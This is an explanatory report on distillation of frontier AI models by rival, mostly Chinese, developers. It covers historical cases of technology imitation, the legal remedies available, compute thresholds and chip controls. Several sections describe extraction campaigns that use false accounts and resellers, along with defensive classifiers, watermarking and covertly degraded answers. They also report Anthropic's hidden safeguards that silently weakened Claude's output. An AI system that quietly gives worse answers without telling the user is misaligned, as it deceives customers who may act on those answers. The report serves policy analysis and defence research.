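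China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with several advantages that Germany had lacked. Its economy and military budget were growing faster, foreign companies were investing heavily, and its spies could take huge amounts of data over computer networks. But Gilli and Gilli judged that China's fighter was still inferior to the F-22 twenty years later. Mauro Gilli said in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers didn't know why.

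Gilli and Gilli blame complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The number of ways components can interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of components, and very small errors can be serious. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Factories that make cars or airliners don't need this precision, so a country can no longer switch its civilian industry to making weapons as easily as Germany did.

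Complexity also makes more of the knowledge tacit. Engineers learn which designs will work by building and testing them, and they can't always explain their choices. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, and when work is spread over so many people, a defector could supply only a fraction of the knowledge. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, it found few records, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

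Two cases can't establish a general law, and the account of the Chinese fighter stops in 2018. The Spectator opinion column *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* has since claimed that China has caught up with the West or passed it. If that is true of fighters, catching up still took China about 25 years, compared with three to five years for Germany with battleships.

Scholars also disagree about which technologies the argument covers. Gilli and Gilli quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it draws more on commercial products. Horowitz and another critic replied in the same journal (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). AI is closer than a stealth fighter to the technology Horowitz described, because it comes from commercial companies and runs on chips that ordinary businesses also buy.

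### What imitation usually costs

Weapons are an extreme case. The economist Edwin Mansfield measured imitation in everyday business by asking American companies about 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. He compared the cost of lawfully imitating each product with the cost of developing it, including research, prototypes, factories and the start of marketing. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original on average and took about 70% as long. No one had yet imitated 14 of the products, so the figures for those are the innovators' own estimates.

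Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven, it cost no less than the original, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents didn't reveal. Patents made less difference than most people would expect. The typical patent added 11% to the cost of imitation, although in prescription drugs it added about 30%. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

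In a separate survey of 100 American companies, Mansfield found that rivals usually knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. If imitation still took 70% as long as the original work, most of the delay must have come from learning to make the product.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

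An AI model's weights are far cheaper to copy than textile, dye or aircraft technology. A company that imitated a chemical had to develop its own process and build its own plant, whereas weights can be copied exactly for almost nothing. AI can therefore spread through copied weights much more easily than the industrial record suggests.

Mansfield's figures are a better guide to distillation. If Ho is right that distillation saves compute several-fold but not tenfold, the follower still needs more than a tenth of the original compute, and perhaps a third. That is cheaper than Mansfield's average but in line with his cheaper cases. The follower must also pay for staff, data and failed trials. The industrial record therefore understates the spread of AI through distillation too, but by much less.

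How much tacit knowledge a follower needs depends on whether it wants to use a model or build its successor. Freedman had the patent for a drug but could not make it. Someone with a model's weights already has the finished product, and many engineers know how to run a model. The dye and fighter cases therefore understate how far existing AI capabilities can spread, and are more relevant to building the next model. American developers have been able to download strong Chinese models for some time without catching up with the companies that made them, much as Du Pont had to work with German inventions for years before it benefited fully from them.

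AI know-how seems to travel faster than chemical know-how did, so the older cases probably understate its spread as well. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Researchers publish many of their methods, and a developer can test an idea with a training run on existing chips instead of building a new plant. People also carry knowledge between AI companies, as they did in the chemical industry. Kao and Tadepalli mention that German chemists brought trade secrets when American companies hired them.

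The need for chips, however, makes frontier models harder for a follower to build and run than the histories of textiles and dyes suggest. Slater found the wood, iron, running water and good craftsmen he needed in Rhode Island, and Basel's dye makers could build their own equipment or buy it. An AI developer needs large numbers of advanced chips that very few factories can make.

A closer parallel is the Soviet Union's attempt to make quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring in the US Navy supplied information on how the Americans made theirs, but Gilli and Gilli explain that Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough for the Soviets to use it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine. A few machine tools were enough to equip a shipyard. A frontier AI developer needs far more chips and has to keep buying new ones,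 so its shortage is harder to make up by smuggling. But a few dozen chips will run one copy of a large open-weight model, so a shortage of chips limits mass use and new training much more than private use of a copied model.

Leaders in earlier industries could rarely take back what had leaked. Britain, for example, could not stop Slater from building spinning machines once he had emigrated. An AI company that keeps its weights private can close a customer's account at any time, although it can't recover the answers the customer has saved. Followers can therefore get somewhat less from models behind an API than the industrial record suggests.

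The nearest equivalent is the Stasi's loss of some of its most productive informants, in many cases probably because they had retired or changed jobs. In their 2017 paper, Glitz and Meyersson used these departures to check their main result. The Stasi received less information in the sectors those informants had covered, and East Germany lost ground to the West as a result. Cutting off a source can therefore slow a follower even after it has collected years of material from that source.

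Released or stolen weights are even harder to take back than exported machines. An imported loom wore out, and an imported fighter jet needs spare parts that its maker can refuse to sell. The history of exported machines therefore understates how lasting a leak of weights is, because weights don't wear out or need maintenance from the developer.

AI also moves much faster than the older industries did. Arkwright's design was 21 years old when Slater built it in Rhode Island, and it was still worth building. American chemists could spend eight or nine years learning from German patents because many of the inventions were still useful at the end. In AI the lag is only a few months, so a follower that heard of the leader's plans after 12 to 18 months, as Mansfield's companies did, would learn little that it didn't already know. One successful copy will therefore keep a follower near the frontier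 for less time than it did in those industries. East Germany's computer industry is a better comparison, since it received more stolen information than any other sector and still lost ground.

When the best models improve quickly, an old copy becomes less valuable to a company competing with the leader, but it remains as capable as before. A cotton mill with outdated machines lost customers to mills with better machines, but a criminal can still use a year-old model to attack any computer system whose owner hasn't fixed the flaws the model can find.

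## Whether law and technical defences can stop distillation

East Germany lost ground in the sectors its informants left, so cutting off a distiller might slow it down even after it has saved millions of answers. A leader can try to do this through the law or by making its models harder to learn from.

Distillation itself is not illegal, Reuters noted in a report carried by AsiaOne. An American developer therefore has to base its case on how the distiller got the model's answers, or on what the distiller had promised not to do with them.

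### Contract and copyright

A Chinese developer usually breaks a contract if it accepts OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms and then trains a rival model on their models' answers. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and in the 2026 campaigns the account holder was often a reseller or an invented person. Even if Anthropic identified the developer behind an account and won damages in California, it would probably need a Chinese court to collect them.

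Copyright would be easier to use abroad, because nearly every country, including China, has joined the Berne Convention, whose members protect the works of each other's authors. But nobody owns the copyright in most of what a model writes, because American law requires a human author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author of the answer. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, by the American law firm Fenwick, reports that the office also rejected the argument that the law must change to counter foreign competition, including from distillers.

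Copying a model's general behaviour does not infringe copyright either, because copyright protects expression, not ideas or methods. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* therefore calls contract "the real battleground". But the gap in copyright may also weaken contract claims, because American courts sometimes refuse to enforce state-law claims that would grant a right federal copyright law withholds.

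### Trade secrets and "improper means"

To win a trade-secret case in the United States, a company must show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret and that the other side acquired it by "improper means". The federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage as improper. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it.

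Distillation resembles reverse engineering in some ways. As Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* explains, the US Supreme Court accepted in 1974 that anyone who lawfully obtains a product may work backwards to its secrets. But the buyer must possess the product free of restrictions, and courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering. *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, by a trade-secret lawyer on Mondaq, adds that an API customer never receives the model, because its owner has chosen to keep it and sell only its answers.

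Lawyers disagree about how strong the developers' legal position is. RIIPL, an institute at Rutgers University, considers it an open question whether terms of use can turn lawful reverse engineering into improper means. Michael Ng, a lawyer quoted in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), is more confident and says the developers are "not powerless".

The developer must also have a secret to protect, and Sokhansanj doubts that a model's ordinary answers qualify, because anyone with an account can get them. The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that anyone could request online. The defendant had allegedly gathered enough of a private database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj thinks the ruling doesn't extend to distillation, because it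 involved a database and alleged copying of code.

The trade-secret argument against distillation is stronger now than when Sokhansanj dismissed it in July 2026. Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence of that. In October Anthropic announced that it had sharply reduced the amount of reasoning distillers were extracting from Claude, so they must have been obtaining some. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning, which is good evidence that the company tried to keep it secret, and a court might treat distillers' use of false accounts as misrepresentation.

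No court appears to have decided whether the law can stop distillation. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes an early test case, filed in February 2025, over extracting data from an AI model. Sokhansanj mentions a recent case of this kind that the parties settled before a judge reached the main question.

Proof is the hardest part of a cross-border distillation case. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, points out that a plaintiff would struggle to link particular outputs to a rival model's abilities. The best evidence would be the rival's training data, and an American court has little power to make a company in Beijing hand it over.

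An American developer could sue in Europe instead, if the Chinese company does business there. But European law also allows some reverse engineering unless a contract restricts it. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* finds no obvious reason to treat querying a public AI service differently.

### Computer-fraud law

Sokhansanj prefers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer and allows both prosecutions and civil suits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability under the Act depends on which parts of a system a person may enter, not on their purpose in entering. A customer who secretly uses a valid account to train a rival model has therefore probably not broken the Act.

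Someone who evades a block might have broken the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used other people's credentials to get protected records from a public state website. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and closes the accounts of distillers it finds. If Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns is right, they look more like *Cuomo* than *Van Buren*, in which a police officer misused a database he was allowed to search.

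This law fits the facts best, but prosecutors would still need a defendant they could bring to court. China does not extradite its own citizens, so American charges against a Chinese developer's staff would mainly stop them from travelling abroad. Prosecutors could do more about resellers and other intermediaries in countries that cooperate with the United States.

### Sanctions and the bills in Congress

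The US can sanction a foreign company without arresting anyone or going to a foreign court. The Commerce Department can put the company on its Entity List, which bars anyone from sending it certain American goods and technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported on 15 October that the department had not yet listed any company for distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for it to do so.

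Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for a different reason, its alleged help to the Chinese military. It has kept releasing strong models and, according to the security agencies, distilling American ones. This record fits Sokhansanj's expectation that sanctions will work better as a punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

The main bill on the subject is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. According to a summary by the lobbying group FDD Action (2026), the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities are extracting the capabilities of closed American models and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Those responsible could then be added to the Entity List or face blocking sanctions, which freeze their property in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office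 (2026) estimated the bill's cost at $35 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

Reports conflict on whether the House has passed the bill. Huxiu wrote on 10 July that it had, but probably mistook a committee vote for one by the full House. The Budget Office recorded only the House Foreign Affairs Committee's approval on 22 April, and *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report from 29 July, also mentioned only the committee. An August copy of PolicySoup's *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still showed the bill at the committee stage. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged its passage.

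A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October, sponsored by the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, it would direct the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

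Harrigan told Johnson that other countries can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for "5 to 10%" of the spending. That would cut spending ten- to twentyfold, far more than the several-fold reduction in compute that Ho attributes to distillation. Congress may therefore be legislating on the assumption of a larger effect than the evidence supports.

Other proposals would restrict who can buy the distilled models. Zhou reports that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, along with any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Depending on how officials interpret "substantially", the ban could cover American products such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, whose developers used data from a Kimi model. The ban would somewhat reduce Chinese developers' indirect influence, but it would not stop them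 from querying Claude.

### The talks in Chengdu

The American government also asked China to act. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on cases of IP theft, but made no concrete commitments.

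China gives up little with that offer as long as American lawyers can't agree that distillation is IP theft. China also has its own reasons to want distillation. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes support for distillation, according to AsiaOne. Reuters found no Chinese government document that told companies to distil American models. An agreement limited to false accounts might be easier to reach, because China could accept it without condemning distillation.

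### How technical defences work

Because the law offers so little help, developers have to rely mostly on their own defences. The simplest is to look for unusual use. Someone building a training set tends to send far more requests than an ordinary customer, often from a new account and on a narrow range of skills. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to compare each subscription with its actual use, and to watch for new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately.

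A developer can also hide or summarise its model's reasoning traces, which student models learn the most from. Customers still get the answer but have less to check it against.

A more aggressive defence alters the answers themselves. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the aim as producing reasoning that remains useful to a reader but is ineffective for training a student model. The security agencies recommend a targeted version, in which companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers.

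Watermarking hides a pattern in the teacher model's text without changing the quality of its answers. An investigator can then test a suspected student model for that pattern. This may prove distillation after the fact, but it doesn't prevent it, so its value depends on whether some authority is willing to act on the proof.

Finally, providers can share what they find. A campaign spread across Anthropic, OpenAI and several cloud companies may look unremarkable to each but become obvious once they compare records. Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj wants Congress or the regulators to give them explicit protection. An existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information offers a model, but its latest extension ran only to 30 September 2026.

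### What the tests found

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defences that change a teacher's answers. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the student was an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 questions, applied each defence to those same answers and trained a new copy of the student on each version. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with no defence and with four of the nine. The last column gives the score an honest customer would get from the defended teacher. In most rows, it is calculated from the proportional losses Jiang reports.

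| Defence | Student, maths | Student, coding | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Most of the defences hurt customers more than the student. Giving wrong answers to 30% of the questions lowered the teacher's maths score by about 18 points and the student's by 1. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect on the student, and only in maths. Jiang suggests that a student can learn from a computer program without any explanation because the program already contains the logic of the solution.

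The 12.6% figure may be misleading, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't make the final answer wrong. Jiang's procedure probably lost many of the answers as well. If so, the experiment exaggerates both the harm to customers and the protection against distillation. A commercial provider can let its model reason in full and then hide the reasoning without changing the answer.

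Jiang also tested only one pair of models and the simplest kind of distiller. A more careful distiller would probably lose less, and a student model from a different family than its teacher might lose more.

Anthropic's own test is closer to what the 2026 campaigns were after. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in the software-engineering test SWE-bench Verified. A student trained on summaries instead solved 71.8%. The failure rate therefore rose from 19.6% to 28.2%, a serious loss for a company trying to match the leader. But a model that solves 71.8% is still very useful, so summaries reduce the benefit of distillation without eliminating it.

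This seems to conflict with Jiang's finding that coding skill survives the loss of reasoning, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. Jiang's coding test consists of writing single short functions. SWE-bench requires a model to search through an existing program and decide what to change, and the finished repair shows little of that process.

Researchers have had mixed results from altering the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a method that reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, much more than earlier methods did. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that DOGe, one of the earlier methods, which preserves the teacher's reasoning ability, lowered the student's performance by only 4.38%. It also found that stronger protection often makes the text read less naturally for customers, even when the answers stay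 correct.

### Anthropic's October measures

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published results from its live service in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which cites "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

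One measure tightens the protection of Claude's reasoning. Customers who build software on the API receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so Claude can continue where it stopped. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. On the newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and extended it to every account with Claude Fable 5.2.

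Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier, a program that recognises and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It lowers usage limits for users who keep trying and, since 24 September, has charged them for blocked requests. The company says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

Whether a reduction of 90 to 99% is enough depends on where in that range it falls. MiniMax's share of the exchanges disclosed in February came to at least 120 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks it takes about 4 billion to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 12 billion, three times that amount, while a 99% cut would have left it with only 1.2 billion. The comparison is rough, since not all of MiniMax's tokens were reasoning.

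Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and with its share sale approaching, it had an interest in reassuring investors. But it also admitted to losing what it called meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business on trillions of tokens, and a company would have little reason to invent such a loss. That volume of tokens is several times Lambert's estimate for the campaigns disclosed in February, so either demand had grown a great deal or Anthropic had earlier missed much of it.

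The lost revenue also explains why a provider might do nothing. Distillers are paying customers, and one company's defences may send them to another. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar measures for this reason, and Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models suggests the concern is justified. Zhou notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for government intervention. That would require nearly all the leading providers to put up defences, including those that would earn more by continuing to sell to distillers.

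### The delay to GLM-5.5

The best evidence that these defences slow Chinese developers is Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5. Two anonymous sources confirmed the delay in a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times, and one blamed it partly on better safeguards. The timing fits, since Anthropic had introduced its main measures between late August and October.

But that is one person's account of one company, and Z.ai did not respond to Reuters. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a jump that large can easily put a developer behind schedule. The same person expected the new American limits on renting chips abroad to cause further delay, but those limits took effect only on 19 November. The project was therefore probably late already, though Z.ai may have begun to change its plans before that date.

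Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, using an existing base model. If the safeguards caused part of the delay, they slowed the company's most ambitious project without stopping its progress. A better test would be whether several Chinese developers fall further behind in the skills that American companies now protect best, such as long coding tasks, while keeping up in others.

### False accusations and secretly worse answers

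A classifier with a low error rate can still flag many honest customers. Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attempt at distillation and the classifier catches 90% of these attempts. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag up to 999. Up to about half of the blocked requests would then come from honest customers, who would still be charged for them. A provider can reduce the risk by reviewing an account's whole history before closing it. But resellers mix ordinary customers' requests with distillers', so closing a reseller's accounts may cut off both.

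The new checks on Claude's reasoning also burden honest developers. Many programs shorten or edit long conversations to save money, and some of these programs now need rewriting. In the meantime, developers can let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

A false accusation by a government would do more damage, because a company on a public list of attackers could lose customers and suppliers before any sanctions. 何 reports concerns that H.R. 8283 relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. Its standard of evidence may also be too weak, so officials could end up repeating what American AI companies tell them about their competitors. The critics want the bill to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and a public summary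 of the evidence for each accusation. The security agencies' advisory shows why that would help, since it lists several American models as teachers of Chinese models that were released earlier than the American ones.

Secretly altered answers raise a different problem because the customer cannot tell that anything is wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it learned how strongly people object to this. If the model's safeguards detected a distillation attempt, a weaker model answered and the customer received a notice, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. But Anthropic had also added hidden safeguards against requests for help developing frontier models. The technical document that disclosed them, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said they would "limit effectiveness" without being visible to the user.

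After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible too, in a statement to Wired quoted by Willison (2026). It had hidden them because people can probe visible safeguards, which therefore have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower, produce fewer false positives and be released sooner. In a fuller statement, which Willison also published, the company concluded that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff".

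Three months later, the security agencies recommended that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This would be more narrowly targeted than Anthropic's hidden safeguards, but would harm anyone the provider wrongly suspected. A hospital or an engineering firm could act on a worse answer without realising it, and a scientist could publish results that depend on one. Customers who heard of the practice might also doubt unaltered answers. An open refusal shows a distiller that it has been detected, but also lets an honest customer complain or go elsewhere.

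## What copying does to chip controls and compute thresholds

American AI companies can't stop everyone from distilling their models, so governments also use policies that don't depend on catching distillers, such as export controls on chips and safety duties that apply above a certain amount of training compute. A developer that copies can stay under a compute threshold fairly easily, but it still needs chips.

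### Rules triggered by training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked. Gupta and Reddie point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that the order's stated purpose was to prevent harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the size of the training run triggered its requirements.

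Training compute is a convenient trigger for regulation because developers plan large runs in advance and so know the figure early, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model is trained. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

Compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, even without copying. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took less than half as much compute as the EU's threshold, while OpenAI's o1, a similar model, took perhaps four times the threshold.

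### How a copied capability stays under the line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what a developer must include when adding up a model's training compute. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the AI Act.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
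| Training any existing weights the developer builds on | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

The biggest gap in compute thresholds is that they leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. If a leader uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and a follower uses 5 × 10²⁴ to train a student that learns from it, the student's total excludes the leader's 10²⁶. But if the teacher's compute were included, a small tool trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would count as a giant model.

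The Commission does count the compute used to generate the answers. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. For a small student model, this adds almost nothing toward the threshold. Generating DeepSeek's examples from R1 took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the threshold.

A very large campaign could add much more. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. At the exchange lengths Lambert estimated for the February campaigns, that comes to between 1.9 and 5 trillion tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if it used a trillion parameters for each token, processing that text took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Even divided among three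 companies, that much compute could push a borderline model over the EU's threshold. But the companies don't know Claude's size either, and reporting a figure would mean admitting to the distillation.

The Commission regards a company that starts from somebody else's weights as the new model's provider, with a provider's duties, only if it changes the model significantly. The usual test is whether the extra training took more than a third of the original compute. Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain the base of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model. DeepSeek's fine-tuning would have needed about 1,500 times more compute to reach a third of that.

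The Commission chose this test because it expects training on that scale to change a model's risks. But much less training can change them too. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model answered harmful requests much less safely after distillation that used far less than a third of its original training compute.

Some lawyers read the guidelines differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says regulators will judge a distilled model by the original's compute as well as its own. That is plausible when a company distils its own model, because the Commission treats a developer's later versions as part of the same model. It doesn't fit a rival that trains on the model's answers without using its weights.

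The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This is the best way to cover a distilled model, but the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A distilled model that matches last year's best model may no longer qualify, though it can do as much harm as that model could. If its developer releases it free of charge under an open licence, the developer is also exempt from most of the documentation duties.

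The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, explicitly covered distillation. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. That could have included a large company's main model. But fine-tuning a distilled model like DeepSeek's takes about 430 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs less than $5,000 even at $10 an hour.

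### Followers big enough to cross the line

The largest followers probably exceed the EU's threshold anyway. Training a model that uses 60 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so if Moonshot trained it on that much text, it would exceed the EU's threshold even using only about 2% of its parameters per token. It could still be well below California's threshold.

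The EU's duties apply to developers anywhere in the world that put a model on the EU market, which includes uploading the weights to a public repository. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, but it would struggle to collect from a company with no staff or property in Europe.

A foreign developer can also exclude the EU in its terms. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the provider. The company would then have the provider's duties, even though it didn't train the model and may know little about how it was trained.

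Gupta and Reddie think regulators should stop treating compute as a measure of danger. They note that Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and that a dataset of Chinese origin can be used to train software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. They would judge systems by regularly updated tests of their capabilities. Their military examples have little to do with copying, because building a ship detector doesn't require a frontier teacher model. Distilled general-purpose models support their argument better, because a student model can acquire some of the capabilities that made its teacher worth regulating. A regulator could still use compute to decide which developers to question early, and tests to decide which finished models need safeguards.

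### Whether distillation replaces chips

Distillation can substitute for chips by reducing the number a follower needs, or complement them by making each chip more useful. The effect depends on what the follower wants.

For a follower that wants to reach a fixed level of ability, distillation is mainly a substitute for compute. Ho estimates that it reduces the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold. Part of the remaining computation also runs on the leader's chips. On the assumptions above, generating the text in those 200 million exchanges took between one and two and a half times as much computation as all of R1's training.

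A follower that wants to keep up with the leader will put whatever it saves by copying into a bigger model or more reinforcement learning, and good starting examples make that training more productive. Moonshot distilled Claude while also looking for more chips abroad. The News International reports that the company recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell processors in an Indonesian data centre. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for one type of Blackwell chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year.

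Distillation is therefore only a partial replacement for chips, and chip controls work better if the leaders also protect their models' answers.

### Wider access and the leader's advance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread while the leader stays ahead. In their model, a developer's spending determines how well its AI performs:

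p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts that money into a number of operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance p. fₕ improves as chips perform more operations per dollar, and fₐ improves as training methods get better.

These improvements have what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect: reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also have a performance effect, because the same spending buys a better model each year, so the leader has a better model by the time a follower can afford to match its earlier one.

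Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. At those rates, reaching a given level of performance would cost about a thirteenth as much after two years. A capability that had cost $100 million would then cost about $8 million, and a leader that spent $100 million again would get one that would have cost $1.3 billion two years earlier.

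In this model, chip controls raise the price a follower pays for computing power. If they tripled it, the follower would have to wait about ten months for progress to make up the difference. Distillation would cancel that delay if it cut the compute the follower needed to a third. The ten-month estimate depends on rates from image recognition and older chips, so it illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict the length of a delay in 2026.

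Distillation also breaks the model's assumption that leaders and followers benefit equally from greater efficiency, because it widens access more than it helps the leader advance. The leader can stay ahead by spending more, and Pilz and colleagues found that the biggest spenders had been increasing their investment faster than others.

The leader loses its advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would be of little use. Something similar may apply to misuse, since a criminal who wants to break into a poorly defended network only needs a model good enough to do it and gains little from having the best.

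Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders and then spread. Distillation doesn't change this order, because a student can only copy skills that a teacher already has. Regulators who test the leaders' models can therefore learn what copies may be able to do some months later. This is a good reason to keep compute thresholds even though they miss many copies.

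### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent advanced American chips that it wasn't allowed to import. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded that its rules didn't cover selling computing power over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But in guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

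Renting chips was very important to at least one company. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for the development of Kimi K3.

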